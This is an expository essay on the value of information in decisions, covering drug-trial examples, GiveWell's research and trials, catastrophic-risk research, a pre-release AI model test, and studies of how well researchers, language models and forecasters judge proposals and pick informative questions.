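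Her main example has two diseases with identical symptoms. Drug A adds ten years of life for patients with one disease and nothing for patients with the other, and Drug B does the reverse. Each adds five years on average, as many trials have confirmed. Drug C works on both diseases but has had only one trial. It adds either two years or ten, with equal chances, for an average of six. All three drugs cost $100 per patient, so a doctor who maximizes expected value prescribes C.

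A conclusive trial of C would cost $5,000. If C adds only two years, the doctor will go back to A or B and get five. If it adds ten, she will keep using C. Patients gain 7.5 years on average with the trial and 6 without it. The same $5,000 spent on C would have bought 300 years of life, so the trial makes up for those years once it guides the treatment of 200 later patients. Askell puts the number of patients at 2,000, which does not follow from her numbers, but the argument works with either figure.

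*A general treatment of the moral value of information* reduces the example to a product:

Value of a trial = number of uses × chance of changing one's mind × average gain from changing it.

For each patient, this is 0.5 × (5 − 2) = 1.5 years. How good C is in the good case doesn't affect this figure, because the doctor already prescribes C. If A and B weren't available, the trial would be worth nothing, however uncertain C might be.

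The product also limits Askell's conclusion to a trial of C. A donation to an untested charity works as a trial only if someone measures the results and a funder later acts on them. A small gift to a charity that nobody is evaluating has no information value, even if the charity's effects are very uncertain.

A tested and an untested option also rarely have the same expected value. Askell (2019), in *Evidence neutrality and the moral value of information*, grants that someone with a sceptical prior might need substantial positive evidence before rating any intervention much above doing nothing. An apparent tie may mean that the estimate for the untested option is too high. Suppose 20 charities all do 10 units of good per dollar, and a funder's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 3. The highest of the 20 estimates will average about 15.6, and research on that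 charity will usually show that it does less good than estimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The usual correction is to move each estimate towards what is typical for such projects, with the least-tested ones moved furthest. Askell's argument holds for ties that remain after this correction. Her more modest proposal, that donors should count the value of information explicitly instead of treating it as an afterthought, does not depend on ties.

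### Perfect information about GiveWell's charities

GiveWell, a non-profit that directs donations to the programmes it judges most cost-effective, publishes its estimates as spreadsheets of single best guesses. In 2022 Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao replaced those guesses with probability distributions and entered the result in a GiveWell contest for critiques of its work. They simulated the true cost-effectiveness of five charities many times, picked the best charity in each simulation, and averaged the values of those picks to get I. The charity that looks best now has an expected value of U. Money spent on research cannot also go to a charity, so perfect information is worth at most (I − U) / I of the budget.

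This share was 11.3%. Nolan and colleagues also calculated it for each charity alone, with the other four fixed at their averages. The table gives cost-effectiveness in units per thousand dollars, where one unit is as good as doubling one person's consumption for a year.

| Charity | Average | 95% interval | Most that research on it alone is worth, as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Keller International | 61 | 47–82 | 0.75% |
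| New Incentives | 52 | 14–117 | 10.3% |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 38 | 23–62 | 0.4% |
| Malaria Consortium | 32 | 20–45 | 0% |
| GiveDirectly | 4 | 2–7 | 0% |

Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A supplements, is the default choice because it has the highest average cost-effectiveness. Nearly all the value of research comes from studying New Incentives, which pays caregivers in northern Nigeria to have their children vaccinated, because its cost-effectiveness is very uncertain and could be far higher than Helen Keller International's. GiveDirectly's cost-effectiveness could double without affecting the decision.

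The figure for New Incentives is also one of the least reliable. Nolan and colleagues say their model of it is probably the least finished of the five, and they could not tell whether its long tails were real or a mistake. Elsewhere, they tended to treat very long tails as mistakes and remove them. Keeping the tails here and removing them elsewhere directly affects the result, because the value of information depends on how often New Incentives turns out to be exceptionally good.

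They took several other shortcuts:

- They assumed that the whole budget goes to one charity, however much it can absorb. In practice, charities have limited funding gaps, which differ by country. The authors think that including these details would probably raise the value of information.
- They treated the charities' uncertainties as independent, although all five estimates depend on the same moral judgements. In some simulations, preventing a child's death counts for more at one charity than at another. The authors suggest lowering the result to allow for this, but do not know by how much.
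- They did not allow for the possibility that a model is wrong, or correct for the optimizer's curse.

They then recommend spending about a tenth of the ceiling, or 1.1% of the budget, because real research is imperfect. The rule comes from Hubbard. A commenter asked for a justification but didn't get one. The theory doesn't justify the rule either, since a real study can be worth anything from nothing to the full ceiling.

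The same method can make further research look valuable only because the existing estimate is rough. Rokebrand spent three days modelling the Catherine Hamlin Fistula Foundation, which treats and helps prevent a severe childbirth injury. The estimated value of perfect information about this one charity was up to 17% of the budget, more than for all five top charities together. Some of the uncertainty behind that figure is real, but some exists only because Rokebrand built the model so quickly. A few more weeks of desk research would be a sensible next step, and might remove much of the apparent value of a larger study.

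### GiveWell's own calculation

GiveWell itself spends 10–20% of its funding on research and evaluation, according to Brown's *How does research affect philanthropy?* That share equals or exceeds the ceiling for the top charities, but GiveWell's research also covers other programmes. About $10 million a year goes to new randomised trials. *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder* (Brown, Salisbury and Ball, 2025) describes the value of information as one input to these funding decisions.

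GiveWell measures cost-effectiveness in multiples of cash, the good done per dollar relative to unconditional cash transfers. In Brown's worked example, a trial costs $2 million. A positive result would lead GiveWell to move $10 million a year for ten years from programmes worth 10 times cash to one worth 11 times cash. GiveWell puts the chance of this at 30%. Each dollar moved does as much extra good as one more dollar of cash transfers, so the expected gain, in dollars of cash transfers, is

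$10 million × 10 × (11 − 10) × 0.3 = $30 million.

This is 15 times the cost of the trial, or about 12 times after discounting the later years. The trial is therefore narrowly better than spending the $2 million directly on programmes 10 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, but changing any one input by about a fifth could remove the advantage.

| Input | GiveWell's figure | Figure at which the trial is worth 10 times cash |
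|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive update | 30% | about 25% |
| Cost-effectiveness after the update | 11 times cash | about 10.8 times cash |
| Money moved each year | $10 million | about $8.2 million |
| Years of funding | 10 | about 8 |
| Cost of the trial | $2 million | about $2.4 million |

The 30% is a guess about GiveWell's future opinion, and few people could reliably tell a 30% chance from a 24% one. Bayes' rule allows a partial check, because the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the present one. If GiveWell now rates the programme at 9 times cash, and there is a 30% chance that the trial raises this to 11, then the other possible estimates must average about 8.1. A funder who finds that average implausibly low should lower the 30% or raise the present estimate.

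The gain is even more sensitive to error because it is the difference between two large numbers. A 2% error in the 11 is enough to reverse the decision.

### Trials that changed GiveWell's mind

Brown reports two trials that did influence funding. In one, GiveWell spent $4 million to test New Incentives' programme at 167 vaccination clinics. The programme raised the uptake of three vaccines by 14 to 21 percentage points, and its effect on the share of fully vaccinated children was 1.7 times GiveWell's earlier best guess. The trial influenced more than $100 million in later grants, but its value is only the extra good that money did at New Incentives compared with its next best use. Still, if the next best use of both the $4 million and the $100 million was 10 times as good as giving people cash, New Incentives had to be only 10.4 times as good as cash for the trial to cover its cost, before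 discounting.

No Lean Season helped poor rural families in Bangladesh send someone away to work in the hungry months before harvest. Earlier trials had found that it raised migration by 22 to 40 percentage points. GiveWell put $250,000 towards another trial, across 110 branches of the lender that ran the programme. This trial found no effect on migration in 2017 and a rise of 12 points in 2018. The programme's estimated cost-effectiveness roughly halved and fell below GiveWell's threshold. Without the trial, GiveWell would probably have given the programme $5 million a year. If the programme had been exactly at the threshold before, moving that money elsewhere gains the equivalent of $2.5 million a year, ten times GiveWell's share of the trial's cost. Brown's worked example counts only positive updates, so its template would need another term to include the gain from a negative update like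 this one.

Surveys, like trials, can provide useful information. GiveWell raised the value it places on preventing the death of a child under five, partly because of a survey of aid recipients. In 2019 it valued this as much as doubling one person's consumption for 47 years, and in 2020 it raised the figure to 100 years. The change affects every comparison between a programme that saves children's lives and one that raises incomes.

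Information grants have since become a regular part of GiveWell's work. GiveWell made 18 of them in 2025, worth about $39 million, according to its *Podcast Episode 26*. In Bauchi, Nigeria, a large trial tested door-to-door delivery of oral rehydration solution, a cheap treatment for diarrhoea. Early results suggest that 3,000 distributors reached about 80% of households with young children, and GiveWell is considering whether to fund the programme at scale. A survey in six Indian cities measured how much iron-fortified flour people eat, and helped GiveWell decide to renew a grant. Three pilots are testing ways to get more from GiveDirectly's cash transfers, for example by building footbridges to markets.

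The two trials show that research can redirect large sums, but GiveWell chose them as examples after it knew the results, so they cannot show whether 30% was a good guess. A proper test would compare the probability GiveWell recorded before each trial with what happened, including in the trials that changed nothing. If all 18 of the 2025 grants had a 30% chance of moving money, five or six should do so, but one year's results could not easily distinguish a true rate of 30% from one of 20%.

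GiveWell has begun checking its forecasts for ordinary programme grants, though not its estimates of the value of information. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) reports that an early $17 million grant to New Incentives probably prevented about 8,000 deaths, twice the forecast, mainly because the cost per child was half what GiveWell had expected. In a programme of chlorine dispensers for drinking water, by contrast, only about a third of the expected number of people used them. GiveWell's Alex Cohen concludes that such estimates are "pretty noisy".

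Errors of this size make research more valuable in general, because there is more to learn and a greater chance of changing a decision. But they also make it hard to calculate the value of any particular trial when the answer depends on the difference between 10 and 11 times cash. GiveWell discovered the problem with the dispensers partly by accident, when a separate study it had funded in Kenya happened to cover some of the same areas and found much lower chlorine use than the charity's own monitoring had. A calculation of that study's value made beforehand would probably have left out the benefit of discovering this problem.

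### Weak projects run "for the info value"

Organisers of effective altruism student groups sometimes use the same uncertainty as an excuse to run a half-prepared event "for the info value", reasoning that they will at least learn whether it works. But if a badly run event fails, they cannot tell whether the idea or the execution was at fault. The event is also worth little as an experiment if no decision depends on the outcome, or if other groups never hear about it and repeat the mistake.

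Organisers at Harvard did report a failure. In autumn 2022 they replaced a reading programme's small fixed groups with two large weekly meetings and let people attend either. About 50 people signed up, but only 20% came in the first week, compared with about 60% under the old format. The organisers concluded that people stay away when nobody will notice their absence. The drop in first-week attendance is fairly good evidence that the new format was worse. The completion rate is weaker evidence, since it fell only from about 15% to 10%, a difference of two or three people in a group of 50.

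## Choosing AI safety research and forecasting questions

GiveWell can compare its forecasts with what a programme later achieved, but researchers who study global catastrophic risk (GCR) have no such record, and they disagree about how much preventing a catastrophe would be worth. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) cites published estimates from $10 billion to infinity. With a range that wide, a calculation in money could justify almost any research budget, so Barrett values research by how much it lowers the cost of reducing the risk.

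Suppose that the best option before the research costs c₁ and cuts the yearly probability of a catastrophe by d₁, and that the best option afterwards costs c₂ and cuts it by d₂. Barrett's formula then amounts to

Value of perfect information = E[ c₁ × d₂ / d₁ − c₂ ].

The first term is what the new reduction in risk would have cost at the old price, and the second is its actual cost. The difference is the most a funder could spend on the research and still get as much safety per dollar as before.

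For example, suppose a food stockpile costs $100 million and cuts the yearly probability by one in a million. An asteroid deflection system costs $200 million and is equally likely to cut it by three in a million or not at all. The stockpile is the better buy on average. If research showed that deflection works, the funder would pay $200 million for a reduction that would cost $300 million at the stockpile's price, saving $100 million. If it showed that deflection fails, the funder would buy the stockpile and save nothing. Knowing in advance is therefore worth $50 million on average.

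Barrett adds that research can have positive value even if the best option stays the same. This seems to conflict with the usual definition. If the estimates used before the research are true averages of what it might find, good and bad news about the same option cancel out, so research that never changes the choice is worth nothing.

His illustration covers asteroids, extinct comets and nuclear war. He argues for analysing such risks together, since a food stockpile would help after either a nuclear war or an impact, and he treats the result only as an upper limit on the value of real research. He lists AI among future risks but calculates nothing for it. To do so, he would need the probability of an AI catastrophe with and without each safety measure, which is harder to estimate than the probability of an impact because astronomers can count asteroids and craters.

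Arguments for AI safety research can also appeal to the value of information without estimating it. One is that research will reveal how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for this difficulty, and wrote that in a pessimistic one its role would be to gather evidence of the danger and raise the alarm. It did not calculate the value of learning which scenario is true, which would depend on how likely each one is and on who would act differently once they knew.

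### A test before release

Suppose a developer has finished a model. Releasing it yields 10 if it is safe and −200 if it has a dangerous flaw, and delaying yields 0. The probability of a flaw is 1%, so releasing has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 7.9. With a perfect test, the developer would release the model only if it was safe, which raises the expected value to 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. The test is therefore worth 9.9 − 7.9 = 2.

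The same test is worth nothing to a developer who would release the model regardless of the result. A developer might do this because of a commercial deadline or a race with a rival, even if it trusted the test. The result could still be worth 2 to the public if it also went to a regulator with the power to stop the release.

Real tests miss some flaws and raise some false alarms. Releasing is better when the probability of a flaw is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%, so an alarm changes the decision only if it raises the probability above that level.

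| Test | Chance of an alarm | Chance of a flaw after an alarm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1% | 100% | 2 |
| Catches 80% of flaws, flags 5% of safe models | 5.75% | 14% | 1.1 |
| Catches 80% of flaws, flags 20% of safe models | 20.6% | 3.9% | 0 |

The last test catches as many flaws as the one above it, but so many of its alarms are false that a sensible developer would ignore them. Research that lowered the false alarm rate from 20% to 5%, and changed nothing else, would raise the test's value from zero to 1.1.

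The value also depends on who bears the harm. A developer that expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage counts a flaw as −20, and the perfect test is worth 0.2 to it. The value does not always rise with concern about the model. When the chance of a flaw is 4.8%, the developer is torn between releasing and delaying, and the perfect test is worth 9.5. At 50%, the developer would delay without the test, and the test is worth 5 because half the time it would permit a release.

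### How well researchers judge proposals

A funder choosing between two research proposals rarely has figures like these, and must rely on someone's judgement of which project matters more. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much experienced AI safety researchers agree in such judgements. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write proposals and had groups of four researchers score them from 1 to 5. The researchers then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

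To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair. Before the discussion, the two sides agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterwards, they agreed on 68% of the preferences researchers held with strong confidence, while agreement on the rest stayed around chance. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which the researcher was strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. They estimate human agreement on these at 77%.

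If one proposal in each pair were worth 10 and the other nothing, a funder choosing at random would average 5, and one who followed a judge that was right 77% of the time would average 7.7. But the 77% applies only to clear cases, and a funder most needs help with close ones. It also measures agreement between researchers, who may share the same mistakes, and the labels record opinions of the proposals rather than the results of carrying them out.

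Language models did worse. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, and Baig and colleagues found others as low as 41%. Each score has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so almost none of the models clearly differed from chance. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one stuck to it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

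Readers of *TASTE* objected that the comparison was uneven because the researchers could talk to each other and the models could not. One author accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another reader estimated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that Fable 5 wrote out very little reasoning, so both may be capable of better judgement than they showed.

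Models seem better at the narrower task of designing experiments for a problem that has already been chosen. In *TasteVal* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 beat a baseline of human experts at this. But the funder mostly needs a different skill, knowing which problem is worth studying.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

Events will resolve some uncertainty about AI even if no one funds research on it. A policymaker who knows which events matter most can watch for them and prepare a response. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to identify these events.

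In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of prediction. Each interviewee first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100. They then named events before then that were at least 10% likely and would significantly change that probability. The study offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

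The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with precise conditions for resolving yes or no. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems will have seriously restricted people's lives in some country, for example through asset freezes that affect at least 1% of the population for more than a year. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event, and the probability they would give to extinction if it happened and if it didn't.

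McCaslin and colleagues call a question's expected effect on these beliefs its value of information. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 1%, and would raise this to 5.5% if an event with a 10% chance happened and lower it to 0.5% if it didn't. Learning whether the event will happen would move their estimate by 0.9 percentage points on average. A more dramatic event might raise the estimate to 50% but have only a one in a thousand chance of happening. Learning about that event would move the estimate by only about 0.1 points on average, so the first question is better to ask.

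The researchers compared 13 of the interview questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. They scored each by the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average. These were the three best of each kind:

| Question | Origin | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
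| Will AI systems seriously restrict people's lives in some country? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Will revenue from deep learning reach a set level? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Will efforts to align superhuman AI succeed? | Platforms | 0.28% |
| Will a machine pass a demanding version of the Turing test? | Platforms | 0.27% |
| Will scientists emulate a brain? | Platforms | 0.23% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions that resolve by 2030, interview questions were on average nine times as informative as platform questions (p = .025). Among questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, interview questions were on average eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

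The questions from forecasting platforms were a weak benchmark, because people there often choose questions that interest them for their own sake, and nobody had designed these questions to predict extinction. Even the best interview question would leave about 94% of the uncertainty unresolved.

With only eight forecasters, one or two people with unusual views could noticeably change an average. The forecasters made some of their judgements in under a minute, about unlikely events many decades away. They were also predicting their own reactions. Someone may expect a disaster to double their estimate of the risk, then find when it happens that their estimate already accounted for it or that the details suggest a lower risk. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking these predicted reactions as the questions begin to resolve in 2030.

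A question's score also depends on whose beliefs it is meant to change. The experts, who were mostly very concerned about AI, learned most from questions about alignment and concrete harms. The superforecasters, who were more sceptical, also valued questions about concrete harms but were less interested in those about alignment. A government advised by the experts might therefore watch for different warning signs from one advised by the superforecasters.

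### Scoring questions by market prices

Researchers can use prediction markets to observe changes in belief instead of asking forecasters to imagine them. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) uses 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events and the price of a bet serves as a rough probability. The researchers asked eight language models to write a crux for each question, meaning a smaller question whose answer would noticeably change the probability of the larger one. The crux had to resolve within a given 30-day period, and each model saw the same news articles, all published before the period began.

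Another model then looked for the answer to the crux and the time at which it became known. Dai and colleagues compared the average market price in the 24 hours before that time, p, with the average in the 24 hours after, p′. They scored the change as

p′ log₂(p′ / p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′) / (1 − p)).

A move from 50% to 60% scores about 0.03 bits. A crux that nobody could resolve scores zero, so a model can't raise its score by generating vague questions.

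Only one answer to a crux comes true, so a single score cannot show how informative the question was in advance. The average score over many cruxes estimates the expected reduction in entropy if market prices are well calibrated and the cruxes caused the price changes. Other news on the same day can also move the price, which would violate the second condition.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. Times picked at random from the same periods averaged 0.007 rather than zero, because prices move anyway. Using hindsight to choose the moment of the largest price change gave 0.129. For a question that starts at 50%, these averages correspond to moves of about 7.5, 5 and 21 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also beat random timing by a statistically significant margin, but the other five models did not. Models can't realistically be expected to reach the hindsight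 figure, since many of the largest moves come from surprises or noise.

One question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by 31 December. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether the French police would identify or arrest a suspect. DeepSeek-V3.1's crux was whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. The police arrested two suspects on 25 October and the market moved sharply, so Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. Traders had largely accounted for the charges by the time they followed four days later, and DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002 bits.

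The charges might have been informative to someone who had missed the arrests. As in Howard's bidding problem, the value of information depends on what the decision maker already knows. A good crux therefore needs to resolve when the news first arrives, and a small change in wording can determine whether it does.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the answers helped other forecasters, by giving three separate models each crux with its eventual answer and asking them to predict the larger question. With Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes, the average squared error of their predictions fell from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's cruxes helped much less, although they had scored nearly as well on price movements. Many of GPT-5.4's best-scoring cruxes asked about public announcements, which can move a market without being strong evidence of what will happen.

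Dai and colleagues did not test the newest models because those models might have learned the outcomes in training. Across the eight models they tested, scores rose with general ability (a correlation of 0.90), so current models may well write better cruxes.

Both studies measure how much beliefs change, which can differ from how much the information improves a decision. In the earlier release example, news that raises the probability of a flaw from 1% to 4% scores about 0.037 bits, but the developer should still release the model. A further rise from 4% to 5.5% scores only about 0.004 bits, but the developer should then delay. A question chosen for a policymaker would need to help determine whether the probability is above or below the level at which the policy should change.

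### Whether forecasts change decisions

Some critics doubt that forecasts reach decision-makers often enough to justify the money spent on them. They object that claiming a forecast informed a policy proves little without evidence of what changed and whether it was an improvement.

The Forecasting Research Institute replies that much of its influence is confidential. It says it has informed AI companies' policies on safeguards for more capable models and advised senior US national security officials. It shares details with its funders but can publish few of them. It also compares itself to organisations that publish data for general use, whose benefits are real but spread among many readers and hard to trace.

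The institute's best public example of forecasts helping to change a real decision concerns benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI models can do. In an earlier forecasting tournament, participants predicted that models would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks. The tournament also showed that disagreements about AI's effects were not due to disagreements about progress on those benchmarks. These results helped persuade the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, to invite proposals for better benchmarks. However, Open Philanthropy also funded the institute's work and was probably more attentive than a typical government department. Estimating the value of the forecasts would still require an estimate of how much the new benchmarks improved later decisions.

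The institute also concedes that experts and superforecasters have often underestimated progress in AI, so a policymaker who trusted their forecasts could have acted too late. The institute is now trying to identify the people who best predict AI progress. It expects AI to reduce the cost of good forecasts by a factor of more than a hundred, which would let officials ask for forecasts about the specific decision they face.

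The institute sees the most promise in conditional forecasts of policy, which estimate how much a measure would reduce a risk. There is no good way to produce these with prediction markets. Finding informative questions is only the first stage of McCaslin and colleagues' project. The later stages are forecasting the effects and costs of policies and then asking policymakers whether the answers were useful. If forecasters estimated that one safeguard would halve the risk of an AI-assisted cyberattack and another would cut it by a tenth, an official could compare those reductions with what each safeguard costs.
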